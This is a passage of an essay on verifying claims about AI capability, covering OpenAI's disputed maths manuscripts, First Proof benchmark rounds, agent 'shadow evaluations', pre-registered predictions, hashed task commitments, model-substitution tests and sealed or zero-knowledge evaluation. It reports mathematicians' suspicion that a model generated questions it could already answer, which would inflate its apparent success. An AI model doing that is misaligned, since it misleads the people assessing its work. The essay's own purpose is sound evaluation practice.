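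Specialists have found the papers slow to work through. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered only seven relevant and that just one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its response described one of the best-known results as a serious hallucination. The model's assessment is much weaker evidence than a Lean check or an expert's reading, because models can make equally serious mistakes when judging proofs and when writing them.

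One of the most prominent results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are too hard to approximate beyond a certain accuracy. The result has a Lean proof, but the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood it, or almost any of the other proofs. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI, and had to ask Astra to assemble claims scattered throughout it.

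Some readers may have thought that mathematicians had already approved the whole batch, because Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted. But according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group had not endorsed the findings, though it said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions. OpenAI arranged a proper review of a later result, its claim on 26 October to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. Two of the people who had proposed the hypothesis agreed to help lead the checking, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

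### How the proofs were made

Outsiders can't tell from a correct proof how many attempts the model needed or whether a person supplied the main idea. They still depend on OpenAI for this information.

OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August. It said it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions to the usual procedure: a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person edited, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI also published shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for ten of the families, but not the prompts or the computing time for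 each problem. Sutherland said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others could run the model.

The model's success rate can't be found by dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems, which gives 9.3%. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems. Some of the published solutions may be wrong, and a family needn't correspond to exactly one of the original problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems it says the model failed to solve. Mathematicians could then see what kinds of problem the model still fails to solve.

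It is also unclear who chose all the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected that the model had generated them. If so, the model may have generated some questions because it already had a way to answer them. Answering such questions is easier than solving a problem that someone else has set. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

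The Navier–Stokes proof led to a more serious dispute about human contributions. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this, because the proof would be equally valid if the model had started from their notes. Someone would have to examine the prompts, the model's records of its work and the data it could access.

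That result also cost far more than the average one. The model worked on it for about 88 hours, and according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it used millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium problems. The same model can therefore appear to have quite different capabilities depending on how much its owner spends.

### Referees who already knew the question

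Outside referees can judge a model's work much more easily if they have spent months on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used such referees in the "shadow evaluations" they describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

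One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model no longer resembles the data the model was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude, further credit for running experiments, and access to the open web. The authors' answers were not online, so the agent could not look them up.

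The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They found the experiments poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept telling the agents the papers were not good enough. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

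The agents were much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for a few logistical problems. Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 of their collaborators for predictions beforehand. Eleven answered the question about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine of them wrongly expected that they would. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent had built and released an iPhone app. A demonstration of either the app or the engineering could have persuaded viewers that AI was ready to do research alone.

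Unlike most demonstrations, this one came with an account of the help people gave the agents. The researchers fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. They also published the reviews, along with the logs for the project whose original paper had since become public.

Two failures are weak evidence about a success rate. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would fail on both 25% of the time. But bad luck is a less likely explanation because the grades were low, both projects had similar mistakes, and a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had many of the same problems, although that agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

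The referees knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this. Blind review would remove some of the bias but not the selection problem, since a company can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that a conference accepts. Conference decisions also depend heavily on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

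### When demonstrations add up to a trend

OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances around the start of August 2026, more than 100 solved problems in September and 372 families of results in October. The number of problems a model solves depends partly on how many it tries. A model that solved 9.3% of problems would get about ten solutions from 108 problems and 372 from 4,000. Nobody can tell how much of the increase came from a better model without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried in August.

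A comparison over a longer period is more informative. In October 2025, OpenAI's researchers were so eager to announce solutions to open problems that they mistook the results of a literature search for new solutions. If GPT-5 could have proved many such results itself, they would probably have published the proofs. A year later, the company had hundreds of claimed solutions, many of which anyone could check with Lean. This is good evidence that the mathematical ability of OpenAI's models increased greatly, though it can't show how fast they improved or how much of the improvement came from spending more on computing.

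Measuring the success rate requires tasks fixed in advance and a report of the failures as well as the successes. First Proof, a project by 11 mathematicians, came close to this in February 2026. They set ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave participants a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten and publishing its attempts. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI at different times thought five or six of the attempts were probably correct, though mathematicians soon saw possible gaps in one of the six.

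The organisers had also tried publicly available models, which confidently wrote proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. Someone who saw just those two would not have known that the models were equally confident about the eight that failed. The difference between these models and OpenAI's internal one is harder to interpret, because mathematicians had worked alongside the internal model, and OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that its method left a lot to be desired.

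First Proof later held its first official round, with a broader range of problems and stricter rules, according to Scientific American. A higher score in that round could simply mean that the new problems were easier. The organisers can't reuse the old problems because the solutions are now public, but they could give each new set to an older model as well, under the same rules and with the same budget.

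Epoch AI keeps a list of problems that nobody has solved. Its *About FrontierMath* explains that the list includes only problems whose solutions a computer can check, and that it ranks them by how much a solution would matter. Problems that models fail to solve stay on the list, so a company can't hide them by announcing only its successes. The list can still make progress look faster than it is if companies spend much more on each new attempt. The list would be a better record of capability if every solution came with its cost and the number of earlier attempts.

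Shadow evaluations could also become a series, because researchers keep writing papers that are not yet public. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models. Each round will need new referees, who may be stricter or more lenient than the last. The researchers would therefore again need to include an older model to distinguish a change in the models from a change in the referees.

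## Ways to let others check private evidence

Mathematicians can examine OpenAI's proofs because it published them. A law firm can't publish its clients' contracts, and Shumer didn't publish a log of his Monday with his essay. People in their position can still give outsiders something to check. The quickest methods take a few minutes, while the most demanding need an AI company's cooperation.

### Stating the claim and predicting the result

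*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) contains a deliberately vague claim that some AI tools will soon be able, at some expense and with some human supervision, to accomplish some research-level tasks, with some success rate and at some level of quality. It observes that most of the public debate is about which versions of this claim are true. A report that a model is "usually perfect" omits nearly all of these details. A precise version, with invented numbers, might be: "In the first week of February 2026, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort in Codex built 9 of the 12 small web apps I asked for, from one prompt each and without help. An app passed if every button did what the prompt described."

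Writing this takes a few minutes if the user kept count. It doesn't show that the claim is true, but readers now know what would contradict it.

A user can also publish a prediction before a model comes out. *FLMNet* (2026), a paper on predicting which adverts people will click, describes a strict way to do this. Before seeing any test results, the researchers fixed the list of models they would report, the comparison, the threshold for success and how they would interpret a result in the opposite direction. A daily user could write, "If the new model completes fewer of my 20 jobs than the old one, I will report a decline and not blame the harness."

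People can build the kind of track record that Goldman recommends by making predictions with probabilities. One common score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Someone who says 90% ten times and is right nine times averages 0.09, but with only six right the average is 0.33, which is worse than always answering 50%. People can also bet on their predictions, so that they lose money if they are wrong, but both sides have to agree on who decides the result.

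Users who claim private knowledge should compare their predictions with those of people who have seen only published benchmarks. A good prediction record doesn't prove that someone learned anything from using models, because a person who only follows the benchmarks might predict just as well.

Recording expectations before a test also helps readers interpret a success. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test models on unpublished problems, asked contributors to its second batch to describe the difficulty of their problems before the test. Richard Schwartz wrote that a model might solve his by translating the proof in one of his published papers, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports that three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating the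 earlier proof. Schwartz's statement makes it harder for enthusiasts to present these solutions as original, or for sceptics to claim afterwards that the problem was trivial.

### Publishing the whole record

Full transcripts show what the model did and how much help the user gave, which is why Laurenzo's session logs were better evidence than her team's memories. If the record includes every attempt, readers can also calculate the success rate. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a study of AI models as graders, comes with every answer it scored, the tasks, the tests and a script, so readers can recalculate all 1,642 scores themselves.

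OpenAI published much less with its 722 manuscripts. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found prompts for only ten of the proofs. They also put the model's claimed success rate far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The new problems may have been harder, but outsiders can't tell without a record of the failures.

Readers also can't be sure that a published record is complete, because a user could delete a bad session or edit a text file. Announcing the number of attempts in advance makes a missing one easier to notice, but doesn't stop someone from rehearsing privately first. Storing transcripts costs almost nothing, but someone has to remove client names, passwords and unpublished code from them, which can remove the evidence too.

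### Letting a sceptic set the tasks

When a sceptic gets poor results, enthusiasts can blame the sceptic's technique, as Weber's supporters could blame rival detectors. In a joint test, the sceptic supplies the tasks and an experienced user operates the model, so the user can't choose favourable tasks and enthusiasts can't blame a failure on the sceptic's inexperience. Two people could try five tasks this way in an afternoon, sharing a screen and counting the hints, though five tasks give only a rough success rate.

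The user may still solve part of the task while "operating" the model, and the sceptic may still choose tasks that nobody could do. First Proof avoided impossible tasks by accepting only questions that their contributors had already solved. Human help was harder to rule out. In the February round, participants ran their own systems. According to The Sociable, the rules prohibited human mathematical ideas, but the organisers did not verify whether participants complied.

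In the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues ran every test themselves. Academic teams put their expertise into a harness and handed over the code. The organisers gave each harness ten problems and 24 hours, with no further interaction. The results therefore reflected the teams' skill at using models, but the teams could not help with the mathematics. The solutions were labelled with random animal names, so referees graded them without knowing which system had written each one.

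Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this count combines four systems, so it isn't a score of 70% for any of them. In the third batch, in October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36 and a harness called ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888, according to First Proof (2026). Both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's own model had solved two fewer in the second batch. This suggests progress, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because the problems had changed and wrong answers now lost points.

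These rounds took a lot of expert time, since each needed about 30 referees. But outsiders can check much more than usual. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) links to the prompt for Astra, the source code of the harnesses, the logs, the human and AI solutions, and the referees' reports.

Choosing tasks based on how older models did on them can make progress look larger than it is. Before the second batch, contributors tried their problems on several models, and none of those models solved any of the ten problems the organisers kept. Selecting problems this way makes sense for a difficult benchmark, but it would be a mistake to count those failures as the older models' score. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of passing any task. If a sceptic keeps only the tasks the older model failed, its recorded score will be 0%, while the newer model will score about 50%. The sceptic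 can avoid this by choosing tasks before trying either model, or by running the older model again on the chosen tasks.

### Showing the evidence to someone bound to secrecy

The law-firm partner in Shumer's essay says AI keeps getting better at his work. He could hire an outside lawyer, under a confidentiality agreement, to test that claim. The lawyer would choose contracts at random from a complete list, run the old and new models on them, grade the results, and publish only the totals and the method. The public would then know that someone other than the partner had examined the work, but would still have to trust the lawyer's competence and independence. The lawyer's report should therefore say who paid, who chose the sample, and whether the firm could block publication.

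First Proof shows how a checker can manage a conflict of interest. The project accepts unrestricted donations from AI companies but doesn't use them to pay its editors or directors. The people who contributed problems agreed not to work for AI companies during the project.

The checker should also grade the work without knowing which model produced it. In a pilot study, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that AI judges changed some of their scores when they learned which model it was.

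Confidentiality can also limit which models a checker can use. First Proof's contributors tried their unpublished problems only on models whose providers agreed to keep no data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so they could not try it beforehand.

### Fixing a secret test in advance

A user who can't publish a set of tasks can still prove that the tasks didn't change after the results came in. This requires a cryptographic commitment, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines as hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about its contents, and binding, meaning that nobody can later open it to show different contents.

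A simple way to commit to a file without revealing it is with a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from the file. The SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing a comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same one. However, if the file is short, a rival could guess its contents by hashing likely phrases until one matched. The user therefore adds a long random string, called a salt, to the file before hashing it.

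For a test with 100 tasks, the steps are:

1. Write a file for each task, containing the prompt, any code or documents it needs, the scoring rule and a salt.
2. Hash each file and publish the numbered list of hashes somewhere that records the date.
3. Run the model on every task. Publish a pass or fail for each number, along with a hash of each transcript.
4. Use a random draw that nobody could have predicted, such as the next lottery numbers, to pick ten tasks.
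5. Reveal those ten files and their transcripts. Anyone can hash them, compare the hashes with the published lists and check the grades.

The user can also publish a single hash for the whole set. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the method, called a Merkle tree. A computer hashes each file, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash is left. To prove that a task was in a set of 100, the user reveals the task and about seven hashes, which are enough to recalculate the final one.

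Suppose the user misreported 20 of the 100 results. The chance that a random sample of ten contains none of them is:

(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

A checker who examines ten results and can recognise any false result will therefore find at least one about 90% of the time. If the checker can recognise only half of the false results, the chance falls to about 66%. Smaller frauds are harder to catch. If only five results are false, even a perfect checker will find at least one only 42% of the time.

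Making a commitment takes little more than an hour of scripting, but it doesn't prevent selective reporting. A user could try 300 tasks in private and then commit to the 100 that the new model handled best. The hashes would show that the tasks hadn't changed since then, but the tasks might not be typical of the user's work. Someone could also publish three sets of hashes under different names and reveal only the most impressive. A rule for choosing tasks, such as "every refactoring job we open in January", leaves less room for such selection.

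A commitment also does not show which model answered. The hash of a transcript proves only that nobody has changed the transcript since the hash was published, so the user could have pasted in another model's answer before then.

### Testing which model a service runs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way for outsiders to detect that a service's model has changed. They send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, many times each, and compare the two sets of answers. Their most efficient test counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token. It then calculates:

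distance = average match within set A + average match within set B − 2 × average match between A and B

Suppose two answers match at 30 positions on average within each set, and at 24 when they come from different sets. The distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24, or 12. If the same model wrote both sets, all three averages should be about 30 and the distance about zero. To test whether a distance of 12 could be due to chance, a computer repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets and recalculates the distance.

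With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as a compressed version of the model or a hidden watermark. It was much weaker against the mildest form of compression. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had released. Each check cost less than $1.

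Outsiders don't have a trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude, so they would have to compare its current answers with ones they saved earlier from the same service. They could then detect a change, but they would not know whether the service ran the advertised model in the first place, or whether the change made the model better or worse.

A service might send only some requests to a different model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report that they can detect this when it affects 10% of requests. Their method uses a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes of computing on their own GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. But Anthropic's routing bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. At that rate, two or three of every 300 requests would have gone to the wrong servers on average, and those servers also ran Sonnet 4.

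*KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the company's official one. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have been profitable and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. It can't check the official service.

The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time, but a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. It is meant to ignore adjustments to the same model, including changes in reasoning effort, so it probably wouldn't warn users if a service lowered the effort without telling them, even though their results might change.

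Tests that compare sets of answers can't establish which model wrote a particular transcript. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks that use a shared seed, a number that determines a model's random choices. With the seed and a copy of the model, a checker can try to reproduce an individual answer, allowing for differences in rounding.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

If the model is secret, its owner has to help prove which model produced a score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it, in this case the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

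The model's owner publishes a hash of the weights, and software converts the model's calculations into a long list of equations. For each test question, the owner produces a proof that weights with the published hash give the reported answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. A customer can later ask for a proof of an answer they received and check whether its hash matches the published one.

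The proofs are quick to check but slow to make. The language model that South and colleagues tested had only 250,000 parameters (weights), whereas commercial models have billions. A single proof took 2,781 seconds to make and 2.69 seconds to check, and required a 219-gigabyte file. A language model needs a separate proof for each token, so a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours of proving, although many computers could share the work.

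South and colleagues suggest that a company could use this method to show that its models were improving on a secret benchmark, using a hash to commit to a fixed set of tasks. But they acknowledge that outsiders would learn nothing from such a result alone. The proof also doesn't show that the company kept the questions out of the model's training data.

By 2026, researchers had reduced the computation needed for cryptographic proofs of inference, mostly by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that an existing system takes around 15 minutes to make a full proof for a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it checks only a small random part of the calculation.

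A neural network calculates in layers, each using the values from the layer before. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the service commits to all these values with a Merkle tree. The checker starts with one value in the output and works back to the input, confirming one value in each layer from the model's weights and the previous layer's values. To hide that it had used a very different model, a service would need false values that were consistent along most such paths. Checking isolated values didn't work as well, because the differences between models appeared mainly in the later layers.

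In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, this check detected models that behaved very differently from the promised one. It gives less assurance when the substitute is a closely related model, such as the previous version of the same product. It also reveals some of the model's internal values, which a company may want to keep secret.

*NanoZK* (2026) keeps the weights secret and makes a separate proof for each layer, so computers can work on the proofs in parallel. Each proof is only about seven kilobytes, but the paper reports sizes only for layers up to 768 values wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019.

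### Running the test in sealed hardware

A less demanding way to show that a score came from a particular model is to trust a chip's manufacturer. Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a record of the software inside, which others can verify.

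Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025), in which a company loads its encrypted model into the sealed area and an evaluator loads an encrypted test. The software runs the test without revealing the tasks to the company or the model to the evaluator. It then publishes the score with a signature that links the score to hashes of the model, the tasks and the scoring code. A private benchmark maker such as Kagi could use this system to test a company's model without sending the company the questions.

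The prototype ran on ordinary processors, not GPUs. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an unsealed GPU, and ran about 110 times more slowly. The researchers also had to compress the model, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so the sealed test would have understated what the original model could do.

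Newer hardware has removed much of this slowdown. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on a GPU with a sealed mode. Recording and signing the evidence added between 0.9% and 2.5% to the running time when the tasks fitted in memory, and between 7.7% and 11.2% when the computer read them from disk as needed. These figures exclude the time added by the sealed mode itself. In *EnclaveX* (2026), attestation took about 1.2 seconds.

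Schnabl and colleagues also noted that sealed GPUs could not work together, which ruled out the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that newer chips also encrypt the links between GPUs.

Outsiders still have to trust the chip manufacturer, and *PAL\*M* assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on chips from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. But this increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the model or the tasks.

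Most daily users can't use sealed execution yet, because the company that runs the model has to offer it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for running models, offered sealed execution through its normal interface.

### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a programmer says, "The new model handles my refactoring work twice as often." Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. The claim could describe a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, and it can't be true if the old model already succeeds more than half the time. A version that others could check would be:

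"Model B completes twice as many refactoring jobs as Model A in a set of 60 from my company's code. Both run at high reasoning effort in the same version of the same harness, with one attempt per job, a one-hour limit and no help. A job counts as complete if all the existing tests pass and a reviewer who doesn't know which model did the work would accept it unedited."

The programmer would also give the full names of both models. The test then has seven steps:

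1. List every refactoring job from the past six months. Use a public random draw to choose 60 for the test and five others for practice, without trying either model first.
2. Use the practice jobs to write instructions for each model, spending the same time on both, since a prompt that suits one may handicap the other.
3. Publish salted hashes of the 60 jobs, together with the instructions, the settings and the rule for interpreting the result.
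4. Have a script restore the code to its state before each job and start a new session for each model, in random order. The script must also delete the later history, where an agent could find the finished change.
5. Remove anything that identifies the model, and give the results to the reviewer.
6. Publish both models' results for every job, including crashes, along with hashes of the transcripts.
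7. Let an outside programmer check a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

A sceptic can add ten jobs from open-source projects. The programmer would report these separately, and anyone with access to both models could repeat them.

The rule for interpreting the result uses a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates. If the whole interval is above 1.5 and includes 2, the programmer can say "about twice as often". If it is above 1 but extends below 1.5, the programmer can conclude that Model B is better by an uncertain factor. If it includes 1, the test has not shown a difference, and if it is entirely below 1, Model B is worse.

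Suppose the 60 jobs turn out like this:

| | Model A passed | Model A failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model B passed | 15 | 21 |
| Model B failed | 3 | 21 |

Model B completed 36 jobs and Model A completed 18, a ratio of 2. The models had different results on 24 jobs, so the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(24/(36 × 18)), or about 0.19, and the interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.9. By the rule, Model B is better, but the programmer can't yet claim "about twice as often". If the true ratio is 2, the programmer would need about 210 jobs for an 80% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.5.

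The checker should concentrate on the 21 jobs that only Model B passed, because the claim depends on them. If Model B had really failed six of these, the ratio would fall to 1.67. Ten jobs drawn at random from all 60 would include at least one of those six 68% of the time, and ten drawn from the 21 would include one 99% of the time. The checker should also examine a few of the other jobs, in case the programmer hid some of Model A's successes there.

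The checker can also rerun some jobs from a separate account, but should draw them from all 60, not just from those that Model B passed and Model A failed. On those jobs, Model B can only do the same or worse the second time, and Model A the same or better, even if the programmer was completely honest. One failed rerun doesn't show that the original result was false.

The published result could then be: "Model B completed 36 of 60 randomly chosen refactoring jobs from one company's code, and Model A completed 18 (ratio 2.0, 95% interval 1.4 to 2.9). An outside programmer examined ten of the 21 jobs that only Model B completed and agreed with all the grades." Grading the 120 results will take 20 hours if each takes ten minutes. A stranger can check the arithmetic and repeat the sceptic's open-source jobs, but has to rely on the outside programmer for the private code and on the AI companies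 for the identity of the models.
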